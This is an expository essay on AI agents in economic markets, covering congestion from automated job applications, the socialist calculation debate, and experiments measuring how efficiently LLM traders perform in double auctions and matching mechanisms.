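Parkes and Wellman also discuss a version of the prisoner's dilemma with a mediator. In the ordinary game, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. They get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 6 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players both defect and get 1 each.

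Now suppose each player can hand the decision to a mediator, a program with a published rule. The mediator cooperates for both players if both use it, and if only one does, it defects for that player. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Cooperate | Defect | Use mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Use mediator** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

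Using the mediator never gives a player less than defecting would, and it gives more if the other player also uses it. In that case, each player gets 4. Software suits this arrangement because a program can be bound to a rule that others can inspect, whereas a person can always change their mind.

Using the mediator is only weakly dominant, however. Against a player who defects, using the mediator and defecting both give a payoff of 1, so neither player gains by switching alone, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium. The players need some reason to expect each other to use the mediator, and they have to trust it to follow its rule. Cooperation may also harm people outside the game, such as customers who pay more when rival shops cooperate to keep prices high.

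### When the agent misreads its principal

An auction that rewards honest bidding does not help a buyer whose agent is wrong about how much she values the item. According to Shahidi and colleagues, this can happen because the buyer can't say what she wants or because the agent misunderstands her. Better models should reduce misunderstandings, but they can only guess unstated preferences from behaviour.

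How much this matters depends on the market. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and how long the sale takes, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the light, the neighbours and dozens of other things. In an earlier draft, Shahidi and colleagues describe a study in which people wrote down what sort of online tasks they liked. One person preferred puzzles and refused to record audio. An LLM could use this description to rank new tasks, and could reasonably guess that the person would also dislike recording video. But choosing a ten-minute task, like selling a house, involves far fewer considerations than buying a house.

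The economist Annie Liang has modelled a market in which "AI clones" search for partners on people's behalf. As Hadfield and Koh explain, the clones can search an infinite population but represent their humans imperfectly. Liang proves that meeting some finite number of people in person gives a better expected match, and that two people are enough if personality has sufficiently many dimensions. The clones' errors are random in her model, so a clone that asked good questions might do better. But the result shows that unlimited search helps little when the agent has an inaccurate description of the person it represents.

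### When everyone's agent applies

Easier search can also fail because it is easier for everyone. Suppose 100 applicants each send 5 job applications, so employers read 500. If agents make applying almost effortless and each applicant sends 50, employers have to read 5,000 to fill the same posts. At three minutes each, the reading time grows from 25 hours to 250. Each applicant has a good reason to send more, because the employer has to spend the time reading them. When everyone sends more, applicants' average chance of getting a job doesn't improve.

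LinkedIn's CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026). Clients of the recruiting software firm Employ received an average of 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 in 2024, according to HR Dive. AI is probably part of the reason, but people also apply for more jobs when hiring is slow. The average time to fill a post fell slightly, from 67.7 to 63.5 days, which would be surprising if employers were overwhelmed by applications.

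Employers can use AI to read applications too, but this solves only part of the problem, because a carefully written letter no longer shows that the applicant was interested enough to spend an hour on it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines an AI writing tool on the platform Freelancer and finds that cover letters became less informative to employers, but finds no evidence of an effect on overall matching or wages. Freelancer's limits on applying may have prevented a flood of applications, so job markets without such limits could fare worse.

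Congestion also makes small trials misleading. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) cites a large-scale study by Altmann and colleagues that gave job seekers online advice. The gains in employment and earnings shrank as more people received the advice. An agent that helps its first thousand users find work may do much less for the next million. Agents can also crowd the same few options because they make similar choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies this in freight, where carriers have limited capacity, and tries to relieve the congestion by changing the information in the agents' prompts.

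Another remedy is to charge people to apply. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Application Costs for Managing Congestion* reports on an online labour market that began charging workers for applications. Workers sent fewer applications, chose more carefully and got better matches. They also took fewer risks, keeping to familiar skills and avoiding employers in other time zones, so the fee may have prevented some unusual but good matches.

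In *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets*, Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2025) tested a fee for attention on a similar platform, where workers could bid to put their application at the top of an employer's list. For comparison, some employers saw the usual list, with no applications moved up. Among these employers, the applications that workers had paid to boost were still about twice as likely to lead to a job, which suggests that workers paid when they were a good match. Boosting raised the chance of being hired by 41 per cent, but employers made no more hires in total and were no happier with the people they hired. The fee revealed useful information, but the researchers could not detect a better allocation.

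*Reducing congestion in labor markets* (Horton, Vasserman and Watt, 2024) describes a free remedy that worked about as well, a cap on applicants that employers could remove with one click. In an experiment, the cap cut applications by 11 per cent, with no discernible effect on the chance of a hire or the quality of the match, so most of the applications it prevented would have been wasted effort.

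Fees may shut a poor applicant out of a job that suits her perfectly. The dating app Hinge gives each user one free "Rose" a week to send to a favourite. A job site could similarly give every applicant the same number of signals to send to employers, but if it also sold extra ones, as Hinge does, the rich would still have an advantage. Websites face a similar problem with agents that visit them constantly, and the internet company Cloudflare now lets site owners charge for each visit.

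A more ambitious solution is to replace the flood of applications with a matching rule. Under deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, each applicant first applies to her favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This continues until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. The result leaves no applicant and employer who would both prefer each other to their assigned matches, and applicants gain nothing by misreporting their preferences.

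A computer can run all these rounds once everyone has submitted a ranking, but few people can rank a thousand jobs. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could produce the rankings from a written description, which would make the rule practical in many more markets. The result would then also depend on how well each agent represented its principal's preferences.

### Sellers respond

Sellers may make their prices hard to compare. Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison documented that online sellers of computer memory in the early 2000s advertised very low prices and made money on shipping and upgrades. Price differences for the same product largely persisted online, although many economists had expected the internet to eliminate them. Sellers can also use AI to write more small print, which could offset an agent's advantage in reading it faster than a person.

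Sellers may also learn too much about buyers. Suppose a product costs 60 to make and sells for 70. A buyer who values it at 100 gains 30, and the seller gains 10. If the seller discovers her true value and makes her a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 99, the total gain is still 40, but she gets only 1. The seller can also now offer the product for 64 to a buyer who values it at 65 and would not have bought it at 70, which adds 5 to the total gain. The market has become more efficient, but the buyers' combined gain has fallen from 30 to 2.

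Varian saw this danger in 1995 but thought that honest mechanisms made it less serious, because their rules stop a bidder's report from being used against him. He also warned that records of past behaviour would let sellers estimate what a buyer would pay, which a single well-designed auction cannot prevent.

Economists have begun to model such responses together with easier search. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models customers who arrive one after another looking for, say, a caterer. An agent can run a series of checks before buying, such as whether the caterer is free that day and can handle an allergy. Later customers see the results and avoid caterers with a poor record, so a good caterer that happens to fail its first few checks may never get another chance. Easier checks make customers willing to keep trying, and Lucier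 and colleagues prove that this never lowers consumers' long-run gains when prices are fixed. When firms set their own prices, the proof covers only markets where the surviving firms are alike.

More thorough checks can do harm. If the platform records only that a caterer failed, later customers can't tell whether it was fully booked or unable to cook without nuts, and they may give up on it too soon. Lucier and colleagues simulated 15 firms and 5,000 customers. With the most thorough checks, an average of 13.3 firms stayed in use when the platform recorded each check, and 6.7 when it recorded only the overall result. In this simulation, thorough checks still left consumers better off. But prices were fixed, so the simulation left out the possibility that stricter checks leave each customer with fewer suitable caterers, who can then charge more. The model also assumes that feedback is honest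 and that agents serve their principals.

Sellers might even pay for a customer's agent to search. *Subsidizing Sequential Search* (2026) models firms that buy tokens, the units of text that an LLM processes, so that the agent can inspect their products. In the model, consumers gain as tokens get cheaper. In a real market, though, a rich seller might pay for more inspection than a seller with better products could afford.

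*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models shoppers who give too much weight to whatever stands out, price or quality. Their AI assistant knows each shopper's preferences perfectly and recommends the best two of three products, but it can still leave some shoppers worse off. Suppose a shopper used to pay 60 for a coffee machine that was worth 100 to her, a gain of 40. The assistant now shows her the same machine at 55 beside a simpler one that costs 35 and is worth 70 to her. The better machine would give her a gain of 45, but it looks expensive next to the simpler one, so she buys the simpler one and gains only 35.

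An agent that made the choice itself would avoid her mistake. But it would also give full weight to quality, which can let the makers of better products raise their prices. Guo and colleagues find that the AI design a platform prefers can leave both the platform and its customers worse off than they would be under the best arrangement without AI.

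## If machines can compute allocations, why keep markets?

In the socialist calculation debate, economists have argued since 1920 about whether a central planner could allocate machines, steel and labour without markets. A planner has to gather data, solve a huge optimisation problem, get people to reveal what they want, and discover things that nobody yet knows. Computers can now solve much of the optimisation problem, and AI is making data easier to gather. AI helps less with getting people to reveal what they want, and least with discovery.

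### Mises, Lange and Hayek

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises imagined a state that owned every factory, machine and raw material. People could still swap consumer goods, so those goods would have exchange rates. A beer drinker, for example, could trade his ration of soft drinks for a teetotaller's beer. But nobody would buy or sell machines, so they would have no prices.

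Mises thought the state would then be unable to compare ways of producing things. Suppose it can get energy by damming a river or by extending a coal mine. The dam needs more concrete and the mine needs more labour. A manager needs prices to add up the cost of each and tell which project uses up more of what people could otherwise have had. Mises accepted that prices leave some things out, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks would spoil.

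The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find prices by trial and error. The board would announce a price for copper and tell managers to produce as cheaply as they could at that price. If factories then asked for 120 tonnes and the mines supplied 100, the board would raise the price. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age" and argued that computers had made the trial and error unnecessary. The right prices are the solution to a set of simultaneous equations, which he thought a computer could solve in less than a second.

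Lange pointed out that a computer can try a wrong price without hurting anyone, whereas a wrong price in a real market makes some people richer and others poorer. But he conceded that some problems would be too large for any computer, and that planners would have to check computed forecasts against what happened in the market.

In his 1945 essay, the source of the tin example, Hayek had already questioned where the numbers in the equations would come from. His example was a shipper who earns his living by filling half-empty steamers, using local knowledge that is out of date once the ship sails. Statistics also lump together goods that differ in quality or location, and those differences may be what matters to a buyer. Some knowledge is tacit, so people can use it but can't fully explain it, like a baker's feel for dough. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot",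 who could learn from prices how scarce everything else had become.

### Parson's Max

In *Max*, the law professor Edward Parson (2020) tests how much of this dispute is about computing power by assuming that computing power is unlimited. He considers three versions of Max, an imaginary AI that runs production while people still choose what to consume and pay for it with money.

"Quantity Max" sends each firm its inputs and an output quota. All the quantities match, but managers can still cut quality, skim off materials or mistreat workers in ways that Max can't detect. Parson therefore rejects this version, no matter how powerful the computer is.

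"Price Max" sets prices and lets firms keep much of their profits, which gives managers a reason to cut costs. But to set the right prices, Price Max needs all the information that market prices already reflect, so if it succeeds, it has mostly reproduced the market.

Parson prefers "Pigovian Max", named after the economist Arthur Pigou. Buyers and sellers agree on a price, and Max adds a tax or subsidy for the effects on everyone else. Suppose a bag of fertiliser costs 20 and does 5 worth of damage to a river. Max adds a tax of 5, and a farmer who values the bag at 22 stops buying it, which is the right result because the bag's full cost is 25.

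So even with unlimited computing power, Parson's preferred planner, Pigovian Max, keeps the market and corrects it. It would still be very powerful. Parson warns that if it set a separate tax for every transaction, someone could use it to penalise people for their religion or for being grumpy.

### Solving the equations

The optimisation problem once looked hopeless. In a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Yuri Maltsev recalls the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joking that a fully detailed plan for one year would take 30,000 years to draw up, even with computers. If computers doubled in speed every two years, then after three decades the same calculation would take less than a year.

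Part of the planner's arithmetic is easy to show. Suppose a unit of steel takes 0.5 units of electricity to make, and a unit of electricity takes 0.2 units of steel. Households want 70 units of steel and 100 of electricity. Total output of steel (S) and electricity (E) must satisfy:

S = 70 + 0.2E
E = 100 + 0.5S

The solution is S = 100 and E = 150. Computers can solve such systems for a great many goods. Choosing among production methods is harder, but the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed how to treat it as an optimisation problem. His method produces a number for each scarce input that works like a price. If one more tonne of steel would let the economy produce 30 more units of value, steel's "shadow price" is 30. This weakens Mises's argument, since a planner with the right data could calculate prices without exchange. It doesn't address Hayek's doubt that the planner could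 get the data.

Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, among the best-known modern defenders of computed planning, propose planning in physical units, with labour time for accounting and repeated adjustments to balance supply and demand. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) compared a planner with a market in a simulated economy of 150 sectors. The score combined losses such as unmet demand, inequality and pollution, so lower was better. The planner averaged 0.10 and the market 0.31 over ten simulated economies.

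This is very weak evidence for planning, as Fernández Salguero himself stresses. Only the planner could use the table of which goods go into making which others. There were also only 140 firms for the 150 sectors, and in one typical run about 41 per cent of sectors had no firm, which would naturally cause shortages.

### Gathering the data

AI has changed the data problem more than Hayek could have expected. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI turns local knowledge into something a head office can own. A shopkeeper may once have known best which customer loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn this from its sales data.

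They model a café manager who puts effort into learning her neighbourhood's tastes. If nobody else can hold this knowledge, it is best that she also owns the ovens, because she can then profit from her effort even if she falls out with head office. If AI can transfer the knowledge, central ownership may be better, and in their model it always is when λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is the factor by which coordinating the cafés multiplies the value of her extra effort, and α is the share of the original value she could produce without head office. If α is 0.2, this condition holds when coordination raises the value by more than 60 per cent.

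Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that a franchise's head office has tacit knowledge too, for example about marketing and supply chains, and that AI could transfer it to restaurant owners. An owner could then forecast demand herself and leave the franchise. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms supports sweeping conclusions about socialism. AI probably makes more knowledge transferable, but this doesn't settle who should use it.

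### Getting people to reveal what they want

A planner also needs to know how much people value different combinations of goods. A large supermarket sells thousands of products, and just 30 can form more than a billion combinations. A shopper who valued one combination per second without stopping would need 34 years to get through them.

In practice, the value of most goods to a shopper depends little on what else she buys, as with bread and batteries. If the values of 30 goods were independent, 30 numbers would be enough to describe her preferences. If goods interacted only in pairs, she would need another 435, one for each pair. An AI agent could estimate these numbers from her past purchases and a few questions. But Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved in 2006 that finding the best allocation can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of goods, even if the method uses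 prices. A market usually falls short of the best allocation, but she only has to choose a basket at current prices, without reporting how she values the other billion possible baskets.

People may also have a reason to lie. Suppose the steel factory claims to need 0.7 units of electricity per unit of steel when it needs 0.5. The planner solves the equations correctly and orders about 173 units of electricity when 150 would do. The factory has about 21 units to spare, which its manager can sell on the side or keep for a bad month.

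AI can make such lies harder to get away with, for instance by checking meters and comparing similar factories. Parson assumes that sensors, penalties and rules that reward honesty would keep the problem manageable, but admits that others may disagree. The auction rules that make honesty a bidder's best strategy still require her to value many bundles and to trust the planner not to use her answers against her later. A manager who reveals that his factory could produce 20 per cent more, for example, may get a higher quota next year.

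### Discovering what nobody knows

Some of the data a planner needs don't exist yet. Lange noted that people start wanting televisions only once someone makes them. He used this to argue for planning, because current prices are a poor guide to investments that will change what people want. But current data are a poor guide to those investments for the same reason, and a faster computer wouldn't change that.

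Daron Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek as concerned with creating information as much as using it. Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025), argue that entrepreneurs discover prices by testing ideas about what consumers will want. Martinelli (2024) goes further in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, arguing that planning eliminates entrepreneurs and that no AI can replace them.

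That seems too strong. Parson suggests that Max could adjust prices to encourage firms to try small variations, and that it could watch what sells and even do its own research. AI could invent thousands of new chairs in a day, but someone would still have to make a few and see whether people bought them.

Another advantage of markets is that an inventor can ask more than one investor for money. If ten investors each have an independent 20 per cent chance of recognising a good idea, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. A single planner gives the inventor only one chance, unless it sets up several independent committees. But if all ten investors rely on the same AI model, they may all reject the same idea, and the market loses much of this advantage.

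### When everyone else has AI too

The economist Alex Tabarrok argued in Marginal Revolution's *Will an AI Ever Be Able To Centrally Plan an Economy?* (2018) that it is a mistake to consider better computers only for the planner. He was willing to suppose that today's computers could run a small economy of 1800. But firms and individuals now use AI too, so a planner has to take their AIs' decisions into account, and it won't be far enough ahead of them to do so. The economy to be planned becomes more complex as computers improve.

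For example, if 20 firms each choose between 2 production plans, there are about a million combinations. If AI agents let each firm consider 10 plans, there are 10²⁰. The agents can also act faster. If the planner needs an hour to collect data and calculate a plan, and agents revise their orders every minute, the plan is 60 revisions out of date when it arrives.

A reader called Alistair objected in the comments that a planner doesn't need to model every agent in detail, because "I don't need to be as smart as you" to guess your lunch. This is a good objection, since shops order roughly the right amount of milk without understanding each customer. And Tabarrok concluded only that an AI could never *perfectly* organise a modern economy, which markets don't do either.

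Another reader replied that small differences can add up. Suppose a factory can make a part from copper or silver, and the planner's rough model treats the two as equally good. Every factory's agent notices that copper is slightly better, so they all ask for copper. The planner rations it, and they all switch to silver. Alistair answered that a real planner would assign metals to the factories. That would stop the swings, but it would also ignore what the agents had noticed.

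Agents might also agree to be predictable. Suppose agents for a hundred shippers keep cancelling and rebooking space on lorries, and each would be better off if they all booked once a day. They could agree to this, which would make the system much easier to plan. But an agent that rebooked at the last minute might get the best space, so the others would need a way to detect and punish it. People without agents might break the rules by accident and be punished too. These rules would also make the market work better, so they are not by themselves a reason to replace it.

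### Two uses of the same computers

Suppose a country has a fixed amount of computing power. It could use all of it for one planner, which receives reports from a million firms, or give each firm an agent with a millionth of it. Each agent can use its firm's knowledge directly, whereas the planner has to collect that knowledge through reports that may be false. But the agents spend some of their computing power trying to outbargain each other, and they have little reason to avoid harming third parties, for example by polluting a river.

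The planner can also coordinate decisions that depend on one another. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that a head office with 100 cafés needs only 100 lines of communication, while cafés that all deal directly with each other need 9,900, counting each direction separately. Prices similarly reduce communication in a market, since each café can look up the price of coffee without contacting the others. Prices are less useful when the cafés must all adopt the same payment system on the same day.

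Real economies already mix central computation with markets. Large firms plan internally and trade with each other. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives the example of an auction, where the bidders know their own values and a central auctioneer picks the winner. Electricity markets in much of the United States work this way on a large scale. Power plants submit offers, and the grid operator's computers work out which plants should run and at what prices. The plants could not realistically solve this optimisation problem by haggling, but the operator relies on their offers, and investors still decide whether to build new plants.

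## Do AI traders reach efficient outcomes in auctions and matching markets?

In 1993, programs that bid at random achieved nearly perfect efficiency in laboratory auctions. LLMs tested in 2026 often did much worse in similar auctions, although most did well when a central rule matched buyers with sellers. Efficiency depends on both the market's rules and its traders, and traders that bargain harder can make the whole market less efficient.

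### Traders that bid at random

In a double auction, the format most major stock exchanges use, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an ask. In experiments the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962, small groups of inexperienced people traded by these rules. Each person knew only their own value or cost, yet prices usually moved close to equilibrium within a few rounds. *Studies on interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a review for the British government, reports that people in such markets typically reach very close to 100 per cent efficiency after a round or two.

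A market of programs that bid at random, without trying to make money, can be about as efficient as a market of people. After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on trading programs, the economist Shyam Sunder began teaching a course in which students wrote such programs. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that the students wanted to compete against a program of his, so he and Dan Gode wrote one whose strategy took a single line of code. Sellers asked a random price between their cost and $200, and buyers bid a random price between 0 and their value. A market of twelve copies was about 99 per cent efficient, virtually the same as the students trading by hand. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this, but none of the many they found changed the result.

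Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared these programs with people and with random traders that could also make losing trades. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the average efficiencies, in per cent, for five markets:

| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
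| Random, losses allowed | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Random, no losing trades | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| People | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

The earlier three-buyer example shows how this can happen. The buyers value the good at 10, 8 and 5, the sellers' costs are 3, 6 and 9, and the largest possible surplus is 9. Suppose asks can go up to 12. The seller with a cost of 3 and the buyer with a value of 10 happen to ask 8.50 and bid 9.10, so they trade at 8.50. Later, the seller with a cost of 6 asks 6.40 and the buyer with a value of 8 bids 7, so they trade at 6.40. The remaining buyer never bids above 5 and the remaining seller never asks below 9, so trading stops after these two trades, which together produce the full surplus of 9.

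Which trades happen is partly luck, but the efficient ones are more likely. A random bid from the buyer at 10 meets a random ask from the seller at 3 about 27 per cent of the time, and one from the seller at 9 less than 2 per cent of the time. The outcome can still be inefficient. If the buyer at 5 trades with the seller at 3 first, the buyer at 10 can trade with the seller at 6, but the buyer at 8 has nobody left to trade with. The surplus is then 2 + 4 = 6, or 67 per cent of the maximum.

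Without a ban on losing trades, all three buyers eventually buy from someone, and the surplus is (10 + 8 + 5) − (3 + 6 + 9) = 5, or 56 per cent of the maximum.

Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. Sunder also describes a simple model of how badly random traders can do, with one pair who should trade and an unlimited number of others who should not. Expected efficiency in this model falls only to about 80 per cent.

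### Where the argument falls short

Prices could be unstable even when efficiency was high. In the example, the two prices were 8.50 and 6.40, although equilibrium prices lie between 6 and 8. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, compared simulations of the random traders with experiments on people. The median standard deviation of prices was 8.53 for the random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for a program that learned from past offers which prices others would accept. Goods can still go to the right people when prices are unstable, but such prices are a poor guide for someone deciding whether to build a factory.

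*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that random traders' average price can also miss the equilibrium when supply and demand are not mirror images. Suppose every seller has a cost of 50 and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should push the price down to about 50. But random sellers never ask less than 50 and often ask far more, so the average stays too high.

Cliff and Bruten's solution was a slightly smarter program called ZIP, short for "zero intelligence plus". A ZIP seller asking 80 raises its price after seeing a rival sell at 90 and lowers it after seeing a rival sell at 70. This small amount of learning brought the results much closer to those of human traders.

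Gjerstad and Shachat also object that the ban on losing trades, which Gode and Sunder treated as a market rule, is a form of rationality, because it describes traders who know their own values and refuse bad deals. An exchange can't stop a buyer from paying too much, since it doesn't know what she thinks the good is worth. To enforce the ban, it would have to question buyers and confiscate their spare cash.

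This objection seems right, and it matters for AI agents because an agent that misjudges its principal's value can make losing trades without realising it. But Gode and Sunder's result is still surprising, because random traders whose only rationality was refusing to trade at a loss reached at least 97 per cent efficiency in all five markets.

### Programs against people

Cleverer programs may not allocate goods better than these simple ones, because they may make their money at the expense of other traders. In 1990 the Santa Fe Institute held a tournament for 30 trading programs, with prizes in proportion to their profits. The winner, written by Todd Kaplan, posted no offers while the others exchanged bids and asks. When the best bid and ask were close together, or time was nearly up, it took the deal if it was profitable.

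Kaplan's program depended on other traders to find the price. If everyone uses it, nobody makes an offer until the last moment. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* describes a follow-up in which profitable strategies became more common over time. Kaplan's program did well at first, but the market became less efficient once most traders used it.

People and programs first traded with each other in a laboratory double auction at IBM. *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001) reports that the programs, improved versions of the learning strategies ZIP and GD, consistently made more profit than people, by about 20 per cent. Overall efficiency was similar to that in earlier experiments, so the programs' advantage came mostly from taking a larger share of the gains from trade. Prices in these mixed markets also stayed far from equilibrium for long periods,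 unlike in markets of only people or only programs.

Ten years later, De Luca and Cliff, in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, tested a newer program called Adaptive-Aggressive, which also beat people. Researchers came to regard it as the best published strategy. The original tests had used fewer than 30,000 simulated market sessions. Snashall and Cliff (2019), in *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, ran more than a million and found that other strategies routinely beat it, depending on the mix of traders. A trading agent that does well against one set of rivals may therefore do badly against another.

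### LLMs in a double auction

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, used LLMs as traders to repeat one of Smith's 1962 experiments. Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with values and costs from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. The equilibrium was six trades a round at $2.00. All the traders in a market used the same model, either GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each market ran for five rounds, and the researchers repeated it ten times per model.

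A round had up to 300 turns. On each turn, the software randomly picked a trader who had not yet traded that round, and that trader could make an offer. An offer had to improve on the best one so far, and if it met the best offer on the other side, the buyer and seller traded at once. The traders could see all past offers but only their own value or cost. Their instructions were to maximise profit and not to trade at a loss, although the market's software allowed loss-making trades.

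The table compares the first and fifth rounds. Price dispersion is Smith's measure of how far prices typically are from equilibrium, as a percentage of the equilibrium price.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price dispersion | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | $2.00 → $1.82 | 20.1 → 15.6 | 47% → 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | $2.33 → $2.13 | 27.6 → 11.7 | 79% → 91% |
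| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | $1.94 → $2.24 | 24.7 → 28.1 | 83% → 72% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | 5 → 6 | $1.80 → $2.03 | 11.8 → 3.5 | – |

None of the three models matched people. By the fifth round, people's prices were typically about 7 cents from equilibrium, while those of GPT-5.4 mini, the best model, were about 23 cents away. GPT-5.4's markets were the least efficient, with efficiency falling to 36 per cent in the fourth round. Yet its average price in the first round was exactly right, so the average price can be a poor guide to efficiency.

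The main problem was that the AI traders conceded too slowly. Most offers improved on the previous one by a single cent, and GPT-5.4 mostly didn't trade until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. If the best bid is $1 and the best ask is $3, closing the gap a cent at a time takes about 200 of the 300 turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro would accept a gap of about 50 cents, so it traded more often. Random traders avoid this deadlock because they often change their offers by large amounts, sometimes giving up profit they could have kept.

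GPT-5.4 was not consistently greedy, however. When the other side had made the first offer in an experiment, GPT-5.4 almost always opened at its own value or cost, which left it no profit. Giving away its whole profit in its first offer and then haggling over single cents is hard to describe as rational.

The design may make the models look worse than they are. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more turns might have produced more trades, but argue that a slow market wastes gains while it adjusts. This depends on how long a turn takes. Two hundred turns would hardly matter on an electronic exchange that handled them in a second, but they would if each required a slow and expensive call to an LLM. The instructions also asked for the "lowest" or "highest" possible price without explaining how to weigh profit against the risk of not trading. A principal who wanted a deal would probably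 have told the agent so. The human results come from a single group, while each figure for the models is an average of ten runs. Random traders in the same market would be a useful comparison, since Gode and Sunder's markets had different values and costs.

### The same traders under five rules

Another experiment shows how much depends on the market's rules. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, gave four buyers values of 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades with a surplus of 120. Chupilkin tested four models under five rules, with ten markets of five periods for each combination, or 1,000 market periods in all. The rules were:

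- **Call market:** everyone submits a sealed bid or ask, and the organiser matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
- **Posted offers:** sellers post fixed prices, and each buyer chooses one or passes.
- **Posted bids:** buyers post fixed prices, and each seller chooses one or passes.
- **Double auction:** traders arrive once each, in random order, and can accept an offer, post one or pass.
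- **Bargaining:** the organiser pairs buyers and sellers at random, and each pair trades if the buyer's single bid is at least the seller's single ask.

The efficiencies, in per cent, were:

| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
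| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

A call market does well partly because moderate bluffing reduces efficiency only slightly. Suppose every buyer bids 10 per cent below her value and every seller asks 10 per cent above his cost. The two best trades still happen. The third fails because the bid of 63 is below the ask of 71.5, but that trade was worth only 5, so efficiency is still 115/120, or 96 per cent.

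Bargaining does badly partly because buyers and sellers are paired at random. Even if every trader made honest offers, some buyers would meet the wrong sellers, and the average surplus would be 101.25, or 84 per cent of the maximum. Gemini's 81 per cent is therefore close to the best possible result with random pairing, while Claude Sonnet's 33 per cent is poor even allowing for it. Completed bargains had prices close to equilibrium, so the lost surplus would not have been visible from prices alone.

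Under posted prices, traders completed only about one and a half trades per period instead of three. One likely reason is that several buyers chose the same cheap seller, who had only one unit. Surprisingly, the side that posted prices also got the smaller share of the gains from trade. Buyers got 84 per cent when sellers posted prices and 14 per cent when buyers did. A principal could therefore do badly even in a market where most worthwhile trades take place.

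Each trader in Chupilkin's double auction acted only once per period, whereas traders in Struski and colleagues' market could keep revising their offers, so the efficiencies of the two markets are not comparable. Chupilkin also used only one set of values and costs and no human traders, so the experiment is better evidence that rules affect outcomes than that any particular rule is best.

### Telling the truth to a matching rule

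In some markets, such as school admissions, applicants submit rankings instead of paying a price. People often misreport their preferences even when the matching rule makes honesty their best strategy, but AI agents might report preferences more truthfully.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five applicants sought places with five employers or schools, each with room for one. The study described the market as one for jobs, high schools or nurseries, used five sets of preferences, and ran each combination of model, description, preferences and matching rule 100 times. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made it easier to work out when misreporting its own would get it a better match.

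Under deferred acceptance, Gale and Shapley's rule of repeated applications and provisional acceptances, the agents reported their preferences truthfully 95 per cent of the time for the two sets of preferences that can be compared with an earlier experiment on people. People in that experiment were truthful about 55 per cent of the time. The agents' instructions explaining the rule came from the same experiment, so the comparison is fairly close. Under random serial dictatorship, where applicants take turns in a random order to get their favourite remaining place, the agents were truthful 99 to 100 per cent of the time. Other studies found that 40 to 60 per cent of people were truthful under this rule, though with different instructions.

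"Top trading cycles" is the exception. Each applicant points to her favourite school, each school points to the applicant it ranks highest, and anyone in a closed loop gets the place they pointed to. Applicants again do best by reporting their true preferences, but Gemini mostly did so only 70 to 90 per cent of the time. People's rates in earlier studies ranged from 56 to 96 per cent, so the agents had no clear advantage. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents may have misunderstood the procedure or looked too hard for a clever strategy.

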